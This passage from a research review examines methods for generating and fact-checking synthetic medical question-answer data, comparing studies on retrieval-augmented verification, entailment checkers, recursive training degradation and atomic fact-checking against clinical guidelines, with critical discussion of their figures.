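The next table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with only the initial training on general text, after further training on different datasets. The last row instead gives the scores of the finished model that wrote the questions.

| Training data | Average of five tests (%) | PubMedQA (%) | Average of the other four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, full method | 68.12 | 80.8 | 64.9 |
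| SAGE without single-concept questions | 66.21 | 77.2 | 63.5 |
| SAGE without multi-concept questions | 66.13 | 77.9 | 63.2 |
| Pairs checked against MeSH definitions | 64.54 | 70.8 | 63.0 |
| SAGE with cruder matching of MeSH terms | 64.02 | 70.4 | 62.4 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, no MeSH | 63.71 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Wrap, written from definitions | 50.20 | 69.5 | 45.4 |
| Genie, written from definitions | 49.98 | 63.9 | 46.5 |
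| None (Qwen3-4B as released) | 62.54 | 71.0 | 60.4 |

More than half of the gap between the full method and the definition check comes from PubMedQA, where the scores were 80.8% and 70.8%. That test supplies the abstract each question is about, so it depends more on reading than on stored facts. A few more false statements in the training data are therefore unlikely to have caused the ten-point loss.

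PubMedQA scores also change for reasons unrelated to verification. When Li and colleagues replaced their method of finding MeSH terms with plain text matching, the score fell to 70.4%, almost the same drop as with the definition check. CoT-Self-Instruct scored 70.0% in the main comparison but averaged 74.3% over three other runs. On the remaining four tests, the full method scored only two points higher than the definition check. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs for the definition check, and the full method's score on GPQA alone had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs, so a two-point gap is suggestive at best.

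Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the checker's size, arguing that small models can't reliably detect subtle contradictions between a pair and a definition. They did not measure this directly, for example by planting errors and counting how many the model caught, but other evidence makes it plausible. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), Qwen3-8B, which is twice the checker's size, accepted 50.6% of the examples that had no supporting evidence. After fine-tuning for the task, it accepted 0.3%.

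The fine-tuned model's result suggests that training matters more than size. *MedVAL* (2025) trained small models, including a version of Qwen3-4B, to check medical text against a reference. Training worked best when a strict filter first removed the less consistent examples. A hospital that can only run a small checker might therefore still get useful verification from one trained for the task.

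The definitions may also be part of the problem. Many medical questions ask about a mechanism or a treatment that the definition of a term doesn't mention. Even a perfect checker would then have no reason to reject the pair, just as the passage about PTPN11 doesn't rule out PTEN.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the two sets differed only in the filter. Li and colleagues label the full method "Consistency + Atomic Gen." and the alternative "Contradiction Filtering". If the alternative kept atomic generation and replaced only the vote, the comparison is between the two filters. If it also dropped atomic generation, the right comparison is with the full method without single-concept questions, which scored 66.21%. The gap would then be 1.7 points, and about three quarters of it would come from PubMedQA.

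### Outside knowledge before the question is written

Li and colleagues conclude that putting the facts into the prompt before the model writes is better than checking for them afterwards. Removing the single-concept questions, the only ones that use definitions, lowered performance by 1.9 points, which fits this conclusion. But removing the multi-concept questions, which use no definitions, lowered it by 2.0 points, so both losses could be due to less variety in question types.

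Comparing SAGE with CoT-Self-Instruct better shows what MeSH contributes, because both methods had the same 1,000 starting questions and use a similar vote. CoT-Self-Instruct scored 63.71%, the best result among the methods that relied on the model's own knowledge. SAGE scored 4.4 points higher with MeSH definitions and 2.5 points higher without them, so more than half of its advantage remained when MeSH supplied only the topics. Li and colleagues found that two other methods, in which the model chose its own medical concepts, kept returning to broad and familiar ones. This agrees with what Alimaskina and colleagues observed when models chose which passages to ask about.

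Better coverage doesn't mean fewer false facts. Li and colleagues tested the trained models on medical questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The SAGE model gave false answers to 20.60% of them and the CoT-Self-Instruct model to 22.61%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 199 questions, which would make the difference four questions. On questions about invented medical matters, the SAGE model made something up 89.3% of the time and the CoT-Self-Instruct model 91.6%. A language model graded a sample of 1,000 pairs, but clinicians did not check the full set, so the share of SAGE's pairs that are medically correct is unknown.

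### Short definitions as a source of questions

The methods that wrote questions directly from documents did far worse, scoring between 46% and 50%. Li and colleagues used the MeSH definitions as the documents so that every method had the same source of knowledge. This looks unfair to methods designed for longer texts, since a one- or two-sentence definition offers little to ask about.

Li and colleagues tested that objection with Genie, one of the four document-based methods. They replaced the definitions with abstracts from PubMed, the library's database of medical research, and roughly doubled the amount of text to match SAGE's. The average score rose only from 49.98% to 50.64%. When they instead added the 1,000 examination questions to the definitions, the average rose to 52.95%. Most of that increase came from PubMedQA, where the score rose from 63.9% to 75.3%, which is further evidence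 that scores on this test depend strongly on the kind of examples in the training data.

So the shortness of the definitions can't explain most of the gap, at least for Genie. Abstracts are still a limited substitute for the guidelines and textbooks that a developer would probably choose, and the test didn't include the other three methods.

The form of the answers is a more likely cause. Document-based methods tend to produce simple recall questions with brief answers, and a model trained on Wrap's data wrote answers averaging 57.5 tokens, compared with 230.3 for SAGE. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on MedQA's original human-written training questions, it scored 56.8% on MedQA. With SAGE's machine-written questions, it averaged 68.2%. They suggest that the human-written sets did worse because many of their answers have no explanation. The scores near 50% are therefore weak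 evidence about whether documents make generated answers more accurate.

### Training on the output again

When developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones, each model's errors and omissions can pass to the next. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, measured this effect on two small models, the 0.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They first trained each model on 5,000 PubMedQA questions with human-written answers. Then, in each of three rounds, the model answered the same questions and they trained it further on its own unfiltered answers. As a control, they repeated the training on the human answers instead.

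They tested every generation on 1,000 other questions. Disease F1, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the diseases named in an answer match those in the reference answer. Another measure is the share of the diseases and chemicals in an answer that also appear in the abstract supplied with the question. The figures below are changes from the first model to the last, averaged over two runs.

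| Measure | 0.5B, own answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease F1 | −0.101 | −0.009 | −0.134 | +0.010 |
| Chemical F1 | −0.086 | +0.034 | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Share of named items found in the abstract | −0.165 | +0.054 | −0.241 | +0.086 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference | −0.063 | −0.022 | −0.080 | −0.014 |
| Answer length (words) | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

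For the larger model, the share of named diseases and chemicals that appeared in the abstract fell by 24 percentage points when the model trained on its own answers, and rose by almost 9 when it trained on human ones. The models did worse on every quality measure in the table after training on their own answers than after training on human ones. Repeated training alone did not cause the decline, so this is good evidence that the generated answers did.

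The scores are weaker evidence that the answers became false. The matching is exact, so a correct synonym counts as a miss, and no expert judged the answers. The larger model's answers also grew from 42 words to 60. Longer answers name more diseases, which can lower the scores even if every statement is true.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with clinical documents, in which clinicians did judge the output. Two physicians edited discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, and an average of 88% in the third and fourth generations. Rare findings in generated radiology reports, including masses, nodules and fractures, had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation. Much of this work used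 GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, but Qwen3-8B also lost specialist vocabulary, using terms for the types of glaucoma 78.5% less often.

He and colleagues then tested filtering as a remedy, using radiology reports and GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. Perplexity reached 211.5 after four generations of training on generated reports alone. It was 8.19 when a quarter of the training data was real, and 8.09 when the data was also filtered. With half the data real and no filter, it was 6.81. Real data therefore made most of the difference, though a factual check might help more than this filter, which favoured generated reports that resembled real ones and did not check their facts.

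SAGE carries less of this risk because Li and colleagues never retrain the model that writes the questions. It still reuses accepted pairs as examples in later prompts, so a wrong pair that passes the vote can influence new ones. The 1,000 original questions stay in the pool, but once SAGE has accepted 10,000 pairs, they make up only one in eleven of the examples if it samples evenly from the pool.

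## Verifying retrieved evidence in stages

Li and colleagues already knew which terms each question was about when they checked their pairs against MeSH definitions. A developer checking pairs against guidelines or research papers usually has to search for the right passage first, and the search often fails. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical students and doctors made 80,502 judgements on 800 answers from language models. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and answers written with the passages were slightly less accurate than answers written without them.

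### Search, selection and the final answer

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions twice, once without retrieval and once with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Half the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half from a question bank for the American medical licensing examination. Every question had an expert's answer, which clinicians or GPT-4o had broken down into the facts an adequate answer must contain.

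The search covered research abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and returned the 16 passages closest in meaning to the question. The annotators counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one required fact, even partly. They also recorded which passages each answer cited, whether its statements were true and whether it included the required facts.

| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
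|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 22% | 22% |
| Search | Required facts that at least one passage supported | 33% | 33% |
| Selection | Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Selection | Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |

Both models received the same 16 passages for each question, and for nearly a third of the questions, none was relevant. The search did worse on the examination questions, where 15% of passages were relevant, which implies about 28% for the patients' questions. An examination question typically describes a case without naming the disease, so the passage that answers it may not resemble the question. Generated questions built around a patient case will probably be hard to check for the same reason.

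The models then did not cite some of the evidence that the search had found. In a revised version of the study, the retrieved passages contained 40.7% of the required facts, somewhat higher than the original figure. The passages that the models cited contained only 30.6% of the required facts for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama.

With RAG, the factuality of GPT-4o's answers fell by up to 6%, and Llama's answers covered over 5% less of the required information. Llama's factuality was also more than 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama used retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy in its answer. In a subtler error, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety. Checking whether the passage supports the claim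 should catch this error, which a relevance check alone could miss.

These declines are small, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which statements were factual (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). This matters less for the comparison between answers with and without RAG, because the same annotator judged all four answers to a given question without knowing which model wrote them or whether it used RAG. The link between irrelevant citations and errors is weaker evidence, since difficult questions may cause both.

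### Filtering passages and rewriting the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search and the selection of passages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the annotators' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. For the search, they had each model answer the question from memory and used that answer, with its reasoning, as the search text. The revised version of the study gives average accuracy on five medical tests for each change.

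| Approach | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Standard RAG | 56.0 | 66.7 |
| RAG with filtered passages | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| RAG with a rewritten search | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| RAG with both | 60.5 | 68.6 |

Both remedies helped, and for the smaller model, using them together improved on standard RAG by almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. The original version of the study highlights a 12-point gain for this model on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. That figure compares the full method with no retrieval, and standard RAG accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points.

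Stronger models gained less or lost accuracy. GPT-4o rose from 75.7% without retrieval to 76.2% with both remedies. GPT-5.4 fell from 82.5% to 79.9% with standard RAG and recovered only to 81.5% with the remedies. Standard RAG lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models tested. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what these sources contain, so relevant passages add little and irrelevant ones can still mislead. Evidence newer than a model's training data, such as a revised guideline, could still help, but few questions in these tests depend on such evidence.

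The filter's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a filter keeps irrelevant passages or discards relevant ones, was only 0.62 against the annotators' judgements. Without training for the task, the same model scored 0.52 and the much larger GPT-4o scored 0.44. As with the chest radiograph checker, training for the task seems to matter more than size, although the trained filter had the advantage of learning this particular definition of relevance.

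Even with both remedies, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited on a set of published clinical cases were irrelevant. With the rewritten search, none of the top eight passages was relevant in 6 of 27 cases, compared with 5 under standard RAG.

One reason is that a model that starts with a wrong answer searches for evidence about that answer. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus B19, so its search returned passages about that infection and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A model that wrongly answers that PTEN causes Noonan syndrome could likewise search mostly for PTEN.

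Hiding the proposed answer while gathering evidence may help. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about pathology images. The checker normally described the image before seeing the candidate answers. When it saw the answers first, its false positive rate rose by about 3 points and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance. For a generated question-answer pair, the equivalent would be to search with the question alone before searching with the answer.

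### VeReaFine and the Noonan question

Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025), in *VeReaFine*, split verification into separate checks of relevance, sufficiency and support. Qwen2.5-7B writes the answers, and MedReason-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, runs the checks. The system answers questions instead of auditing finished question-answer pairs, but the question "What causes Noonan syndrome?" shows how each step could deal with the PTEN error.

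1. A search model picks ten passages from medical sources such as PubMed abstracts, and a larger model reranks them. For this question, they might include one naming PTPN11 as the most common cause and several about heart defects.
2. The checker keeps the passages that bear on the question. It should keep the one about PTPN11 and drop one about heart surgery.
3. The checker decides whether the kept passages are enough to answer the question. The PTPN11 passage doesn't show which other genes are involved, so the checker should write a new search for a full list. The system can go through this loop up to three times, and a later search might find a table like Roberts's.
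4. Qwen2.5-7B drafts an answer from the kept passages. Suppose it names PTPN11, SOS1 and PTEN.
5. The checker labels each claim as supported or unsupported. With the full table, it should mark the first two genes as supported and PTEN as unsupported.
6. Qwen2.5-7B receives the list of unsupported claims and revises the draft. The checker looks at the new version, and the system then returns it even if some claims are still unsupported.

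The sufficiency check in step 3 matters most when the evidence is incomplete. If the checker stopped at the PTPN11 passage, it would still flag PTEN, because nothing in the passage supports it, but it would also flag SOS1, which is one of the causes. *RSIMed* has the opposite rule, rejecting a pair only if the evidence contradicts it, so it would accept both genes. When evidence is missing, a checker that requires support rejects true claims, while one that looks for contradictions accepts false ones. Only better evidence fixes both problems, and getting it depends on the checker detecting that something is missing. Phasook and colleagues don't report how often MedReason-8B did so.

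### Results on generated questions

Phasook and colleagues entered VeReaFine in ClinIQLink, a competition run by the US National Library of Medicine. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) report in *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* that the organisers used Llama-3.3-70B to help produce about 20,000 question-answer pairs from medical texts, each linked to its source passage. Paid medical students then checked pairs against those passages. The organisers withheld 1,062 pairs that reviewers had commented on or disputed, and had 5,118 verified pairs when they finalised the test set. If the two groups don't overlap, reviewers raised a concern about roughly one in six of these pairs.

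Linking a pair to its source when it is written avoids the search failures that Kim and colleagues measured. The passage may still be wrong or incomplete, but the checker starts with the right text. Llama-3.3-70B also came first among the 25 systems on the competition's leaderboard. It may have been the best model, but helping to write the questions could have given it an advantage.

Phasook and colleagues report results on 500 questions in four open-ended formats. In two formats, the model gives a short answer or a chain of reasoning. In the other two, which the organisers call inverse, it explains why a given answer is wrong or finds the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model in the comparison is the larger *m1* model, which answered without retrieval.

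| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B alone | VeReaFine | *m1*, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, recall | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Explain the wrong answer, recall | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Chain of reasoning, recall | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Find the faulty step, recall | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |
| Reasoning steps identified | 0.508 | 0.751 | 0.826 |

Recall here measures how closely an answer matches the reference in meaning. The table gives the 75th percentile, so about three quarters of VeReaFine's short answers scored 0.269 or lower. VeReaFine improved on Qwen2.5-7B alone in every row and came close to *m1* or passed it in most of them. The two identical values of 0.387 may be a copying error, since *m1* was well ahead of both other systems at finding the faulty step in the organisers' own scores.

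These results can't show that the verification helped, because Phasook and colleagues didn't test the same system with retrieval but without the checker. They acknowledge this and explain that the competition allowed only three submissions. Unlike plain Qwen2.5-7B, VeReaFine has retrieved documents, a second model and a chance to revise, and any of these could have produced the gain.

The baseline was also unusually weak. On the organisers' leaderboard, the team's third submission, apparently the plain Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.223 over the four open-ended formats, compared with 0.321 for VeReaFine. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which the organisers ran without documents or a checker, averaged 0.335. A 7-billion-parameter model normally does better than a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family, so much of VeReaFine's apparent gain may come from a fault in how the team ran its baseline.

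Neither comparison is very reliable, because Colelough and colleagues concluded that their automatic measures were "not effective" for judging open-ended answers. They also describe the submitted system differently, with up to 20 passages and four rounds, so the steps above may not exactly match the version that produced the scores. VeReaFine came 22nd overall, largely because it scored 4.7% on multiple-choice questions, which Phasook and colleagues had not designed it to answer. Guessing among four options would average 25%, so the system probably often failed to give its answer in the required form.

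*Rethinking LLM Verification* comes closer to separating the effect of evidence from the effect of a second look. A model first judges each answer option as true, false or unknown. If any verdict is unknown, it judges the options again with entries from SNOMED CT. Accuracy rose with the entries, but a second look without them gave GPT-5.5 no significant gain. That test used only 100 questions, so a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. The result favours outside evidence but does not rule out some benefit from the second look.

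### Why revision can still lower factuality

Phasook and colleagues argue that a round of checking and revision can't make an answer less factual, provided the checker has "non-negative correction fidelity", meaning that its corrections never do more harm than good.

An experiment would have to establish that revising an answer corrects more claims than it makes wrong, because an answer that starts out mostly right has far more correct claims than incorrect ones. Access to documents may well improve this balance, but it doesn't guarantee that corrections will outnumber new errors.

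VeReaFine could make an answer worse if the checker labelled SOS1 as unsupported because the search had missed the full gene table. Qwen2.5-7B might then replace SOS1 with a gene that doesn't cause the syndrome, which would lower factuality. Or it might delete SOS1, leaving an accurate but less complete answer, and a measure of factuality alone wouldn't detect that loss.

A developer building a data set could instead discard question-answer pairs whose answers still contain unsupported claims at the checker's final review.

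### Testing a rationale by entailment

Checking whether a passage supports a claim is a long-standing task in language research. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is. The ibuprofen study doesn't entail that 400 mg is the safest dose, even though it mentions the drug and the dose. An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

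Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, compared an entailment classifier with a general language model as the checker in the same system. The check is external verification as this report uses the term, because it relies on retrieved passages and a second model, although they call it self-reflection. A DeepSeek model writes an answer and a rationale from the passages. The checker compares each statement in the rationale with every passage and counts it as supported if its confidence in the best match exceeds 0.5. If at least 70% of the statements are supported, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it adds the unsupported statements to the search text, finds new passages and has DeepSeek answer again.

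The 70% threshold could let the PTEN error through. Suppose a rationale states that Noonan syndrome is genetic, causes short stature, causes heart defects and results from a mutation in PTEN. The passages support three of the four statements, or 75%, so the system accepts the answer even though the only statement that matters is false. If the checker rejects a rationale with this error, the next search includes the unsupported statement about PTEN. That search could find a passage that shows whether PTEN is responsible, or it could repeat the mistake in the ehrlichiosis case.

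Ryan and colleagues combined BM25, which matches words, with Contriever, which matches meaning, to find passages. Each method gives a passage a score of 1/(60 + rank), and the system adds the two scores, which favours passages that both methods find. A passage that one method ranks first and the other ranks third scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. This is roughly twice the score of a passage that one method ranks first and the other does not find.

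| System | PubMedQA (%) | MedQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone, no checker | 66.8 | 41.7 |
| Contriever alone, no checker | 67.9 | 43.3 |
| Both searches, no checker | 69.1 | 80.0 |
| Both searches, entailment classifier | 79.8 | 83.3 |
| Both searches, Llama-3.1-8B as checker | 78.8 | 82.9 |

The entailment classifier, a version of RoBERTa, is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and did slightly better on both tests. Ryan and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions across the two tests. If half came from each, the classifier's lead was about five questions on PubMedQA and two on MedQA. This lead is too small to show that the classifier is the better checker, but it suggests that a small model can be good enough for this job.

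Adding the classifier raised accuracy by 10.7 points on PubMedQA and 3.3 on MedQA. Unlike the VeReaFine experiment, this comparison includes retrieval without a checker. But the checker also adds searches and attempts, and Ryan and colleagues didn't test a second round that ran regardless of the verdict. They conclude that most of the gain comes from repeating the process rather than from the choice of checker. The two checkers scored similarly, which fits that explanation but could also mean they were equally good at finding bad rationales.

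The PubMedQA gain may also be inflated because Ryan and colleagues removed every question whose answer was "maybe". With only "yes" and "no" left, a model that changes a wrong answer automatically gives the right one.

Some of the MedQA scores are hard to believe. Merging two ranked lists nearly doubled the accuracy, from about 43% to 80%. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answered about 75% of such questions correctly without any documents, so scores near 40% probably reflect a problem other than missing evidence. Ryan and colleagues didn't report DeepSeek's accuracy without retrieval, which would have helped explain the low scores. Their figures for successive rounds also don't match the final scores. Accuracy rose in the second round from 79.3% to 86.1% on MedQA and from 69.8% to 83.3% on PubMedQA, then stayed level or fell slightly in the third. The final scores are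 about three points lower on both tests.

More evidence can also make an answer less faithful to its sources. In *PubMed Reasoner* (2026), a model reflects on what it has retrieved and brings in a wider range of evidence. With this stage, GPT-4.1's rating of the soundness of the model's reasoning rose from 3.42 to 3.55 out of 5, but its rating of how well the evidence supported the explanations fell from 3.55 to 3.43.

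An entailment check may improve the match between claims and sources without improving the answers. Removing the check from *VeriCite* (2025), a system for general questions, barely changed answer accuracy but sharply reduced citation quality. Better citations could still help when a generated pair includes a rationale, because a reviewer needs to know which passage supports which claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) also compares each claim with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between items such as genes and diseases. A graph might expose the PTEN error when the passages don't mention the gene, though medical knowledge graphs are also incomplete.

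### Detecting a single changed word

Accuracy on exam questions measures a checker only indirectly, since a system can reach the right answer without noticing false statements. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested detection directly in *MEDFABRIC* by having models judge whether a medical answer was true or contained a planted error. GPT-4o first rewrote human-written answers in its own style, then made a false copy of each, usually by changing a single word or number. For example, it changed a finding about patients "with" head injuries to one about patients "without" them. Because GPT-4o wrote both versions, a detector can't tell them apart by recognizing machine-written text.

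The set contains 646 such pairs of answers. Kwok and colleagues scored detectors by macro F1, which averages performance on true and false answers. Random guessing scores about 50, and giving the same verdict every time scores 33.3.

| Evidence given to the checker | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 71.1 | 91.3 |
| The passage found by a search | 68.2 | 89.5 |
| None | 57.4 | 60.2 |
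| A deliberately wrong passage | 35.0 | 47.2 |

Having to find the evidence lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.8, because the search was unusually easy. Each question had one clearly matching passage, which the search ranked first 93% to 97% of the time. Adding 997 other medical passages reduced this to between 87% and 91% and lowered the detectors' scores by another one or two points. In the study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the search found nothing relevant for nearly a third of the questions, so searching in practice probably lowers scores by much more than two or three points.

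Detectors can score much worse when the retrieved passage is wrong. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the passage and are misled by it. Qwen3-4B's score of 35.0 is close to what a detector would get by giving every answer the same verdict, so it may have labelled nearly every answer false because the passage supported none of them. The score alone doesn't show which verdict the model favoured. A developer would need to know, because rejecting everything wastes good question-answer pairs and accepting everything lets all the errors through.

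Without a passage, GPT-4o judges answers that it wrote itself, which is close to self-reflection. Its score rose from 60.2 to 89.5 with a retrieved passage, which is among the most direct evidence that documents help a model find errors in its own medical writing. But the questions already existed, and GPT-4o was told to make the errors. Kwok and colleagues also kept only the false answers that GPT-4o had preferred to the true ones, which would lower its score when it had no passage. Qwen3-4B didn't write or select the answers, so its smaller gain of 10.8 points is probably a fairer guide to how much retrieval helps.

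The entailment classifier in this experiment, DeBERTa-MNLI, did much worse than the language models. It scored 56.6 when given the correct passage, compared with 71.1 for Qwen3-4B. This is a reason for caution about the classifier's narrow lead in *Self-MedRAG*, where the researchers measured final answers and not the errors that each checker caught. A classifier trained on general text may miss a single changed medical term when every other word matches the passage.

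Some changes were harder to catch than others. One detector that used evidence caught 82.4% of reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower", and 76.5% of changed numbers. It caught around 65% of swapped terms, such as replacing PTPN11 with PTEN, and 58.8% of added or removed negations.

Three people with biomedical training compared the true and false versions of 120 answers side by side, using a retrieved excerpt, and their majority verdict scored 53.3, little better than chance. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to excerpts that didn't contain the contradicting fact. When they settled disputed cases using the full source documents, they confirmed a real error in 85.8% of the false answers. This explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 89.5 with a retrieved passage, unless the model received more text than the reviewers did or detected some trace of its own editing.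 The practical lesson for developers is to give clinicians the whole document when they review generated pairs.

Kwok and colleagues also tried to avoid the damage from wrong passages by having their detector give no verdict when a passage shared too few important words with the question. When half the passages were correct and half were wrong, this left about half the cases for human review and raised the score on the rest from 61.0 to 74.2. The wrong passages in this test were easy to recognise, as their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. A real search returns passages because they resemble the question, so its mistakes would be harder to screen out. For example, a passage about heart defects in Noonan syndrome could easily pass the word-overlap check for a question about the syndrome's genes.

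## Fact-by-fact checking against guidelines compared with self-refinement

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, come closest to directly comparing self-reflection with evidence checking on medical text. They had eight models answer the same medical questions, then tried to improve the answers with two methods. In Self-Refine, a model writes feedback on its answer and then rewrites it. Atomic fact-checking splits an answer into its smallest checkable statements and compares each one with clinical guidelines. Both methods raised every model's score. GPT-4o improved more with Self-Refine, two open models improved more with fact-checking, and the other five showed no significant difference between the two.

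The models wrote their first answers with guideline passages in the prompt, so the comparison measures what each method adds to retrieval-augmented generation. The models generated only the answers, because the questions already existed.

### From one answer to seven facts

Fact-checking takes five steps.

1. The system retrieves the seven guideline passages closest in meaning to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.
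2. The model splits the answer into atomic facts, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Half of the answers contained seven facts or fewer.
3. The system retrieves seven new passages for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. The model rebuilds the full answer around the rewritten facts.

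Checking each fact separately prevents the true statements in an answer from offsetting a false one, which could happen under the 70% rule in *Self-MedRAG*.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o performed all five steps, so it checked its own output, though against outside evidence. Phasook and colleagues instead gave the checking to a second model. It is doubtful that GPT-4o can check its own work reliably, since it accepted about half of its wrong PubMedQA answers when Zhan and colleagues asked it to review them.

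GPT-4o also has trouble checking other models' claims. A second Chinese dataset called *MedFact*, separate from the one on errors in medical texts, tests whether models can check claims from machine-written answers. GPT-4o labelled 67.5% of the claims correctly, compared with 88.9% for people. Its F1 score was 82.6 out of 100 for supported claims but only 45.5 for refuted ones, which a checker most needs to catch. People scored 95.8 and 84.2 respectively.

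### New passages and worked examples

Vladika and colleagues chose their settings using 50 questions about prostate cancer. Retrieving new passages for each fact gave higher sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged facts that are really wrong) than reusing the passages behind the original answer. One likely reason is that passages that misled the model once will mislead it again. A search for one claim can also find a dosage table that a search for the whole question would miss. But a search for a false claim may return text that seems to support it, as happened when a model searched for parvovirus and missed ehrlichiosis.

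The number of worked examples in the prompts mattered even more. With no examples, GPT-4o flagged few facts, almost always correctly. With four, it caught far more errors but also flagged many correct facts. About 8% of the facts in these answers were wrong, so the last two columns of the table show the results expected at the measured rates for 1,000 facts, 80 of them wrong.

| Worked examples | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Wrong facts caught, of 80 | Right facts flagged, of 920 |
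|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 95 | 35 | 2 |
| One | 62 | 71 | 50 | 20 |
| Four | 78 | 61 | 62 | 40 |

Going from no examples to four catches 27 more errors but also flags 38 more true statements. Vladika and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm, which the rewriting step could still dismiss. The final system's precision on the same questions was 66%, possibly because the repeated checks they added removed some false alarms.

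How often rewriting turns a wrongly flagged true fact into a false one depends on the model. On the prostate questions, GPT-4o never did this, while Gemma 3 27B did it to 30% of such facts, MedGemma 27B to 44% and Llama 3 70B to 50%. These percentages are rough because each model wrongly flagged only 2% or 3% of all its facts.

False alarms matter more when a developer uses the checker to filter question-answer pairs. GPT-4o's specificity of 96% on the prostate questions applies to single facts, and an answer with seven true facts has seven chances of a false alarm. If these are independent, the answer passes with probability 0.96⁷, or 75%, so a developer who discarded every pair with a flagged fact would lose a quarter of the sound ones. At a specificity of 99%, the loss would be about 7%. The prompt with no examples might therefore suit a developer who needs to keep most pairs, and the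 prompt with four might suit one who is building a small test set and can easily generate more.

Taking several verdicts on each fact slightly improved the balance between precision and sensitivity but lowered sensitivity, so Vladika and colleagues left it out.

### Expert ratings on four sets of questions

Medical experts then judged GPT-4o's verdicts and compared each original answer with the corrected one. Besides the prostate questions, they rated 60 new questions on prostate and breast cancer, 65 neurology questions from an earlier study, and 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

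| Measure (%) | Prostate | Prostate and breast | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78 | 47 | 46 | 52 |
| Specificity | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Precision | 66 | 100 | 85 | 86 |
| Hallucinations detected | 50 | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| Inaccurate statements detected | 58 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| Answers improved | 20 | 10 | 50 | 7.7 |
| Answers worsened | 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 3 |

The checker's sensitivity was 78% on the prostate questions, which were used to choose the settings, and about 50% on the neurology questions and the second cancer set. One would expect this gap if the prompts suited the prostate questions especially well, though Vladika and colleagues see no overfitting because the results on the other two sets are similar. On new material, the checker would probably miss about half the errors.

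Based on the percentages, 41 of the 215 answers improved and 9 got worse. This is a good ratio for a method that revises answers, and it was achieved largely because the method often leaves answers unchanged. On the second cancer set, GPT-4o found nothing to change in 88% of the answers.

Nearly half of the improved answers came from the tumour board, where GPT-4o flagged at least one fact in 80% of cases. Vladika and colleagues point out that the guidelines held no ready-made answers to these cases, which left more room for improvement. The size of the benefit is less certain, because one medically trained scientist rated these answers under a radiation oncologist's supervision, and an earlier version of the study by Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) reported the share improved as 40%.

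Four blinded physicians rated the second cancer set and all agreed in 85% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. Vladika and colleagues call the low value an artifact of high chance agreement, since nearly all of GPT-4o's verdicts were right. That explains part of it, but the physicians also disagreed about the few verdicts that seemed wrong. The agreement figures and the 4% rate of ties imply that when one physician considered a verdict wrong, a second agreed only about one time in five. The 47% sensitivity on this set depends on those contested cases.

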